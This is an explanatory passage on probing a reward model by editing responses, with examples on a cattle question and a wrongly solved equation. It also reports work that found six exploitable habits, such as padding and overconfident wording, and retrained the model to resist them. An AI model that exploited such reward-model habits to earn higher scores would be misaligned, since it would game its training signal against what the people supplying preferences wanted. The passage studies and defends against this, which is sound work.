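The test uses only the direction of each score change, and an edit may change more than intended. For one pair of responses to the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed explanation is that the better response answers directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But that response was muddled about whether cattle have wings, so the edit also made it more accurate. Removing the direct opening from the better response, which kept the correct answer at the end, lowered its score by only 1.3. The smaller change is probably the fairer estimate of the opening's effect.

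The edits can also expose faults in the reward model. In another pair, both responses solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$ incorrectly, one giving 24 and the other 4, when the answer is −1. The reward model gives a higher score to the response with worked steps, and that score falls by 3.6 when the steps are removed. The model therefore rewards visible working even when the working is wrong, which is probably not what the people who supplied the comparisons wanted.

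He and colleagues used the explainer to find six such habits in one reward model, including padding and overly confident wording. They added each habit to rejected responses and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement came from the extra training and about 2.5 points came from targeting the habits.
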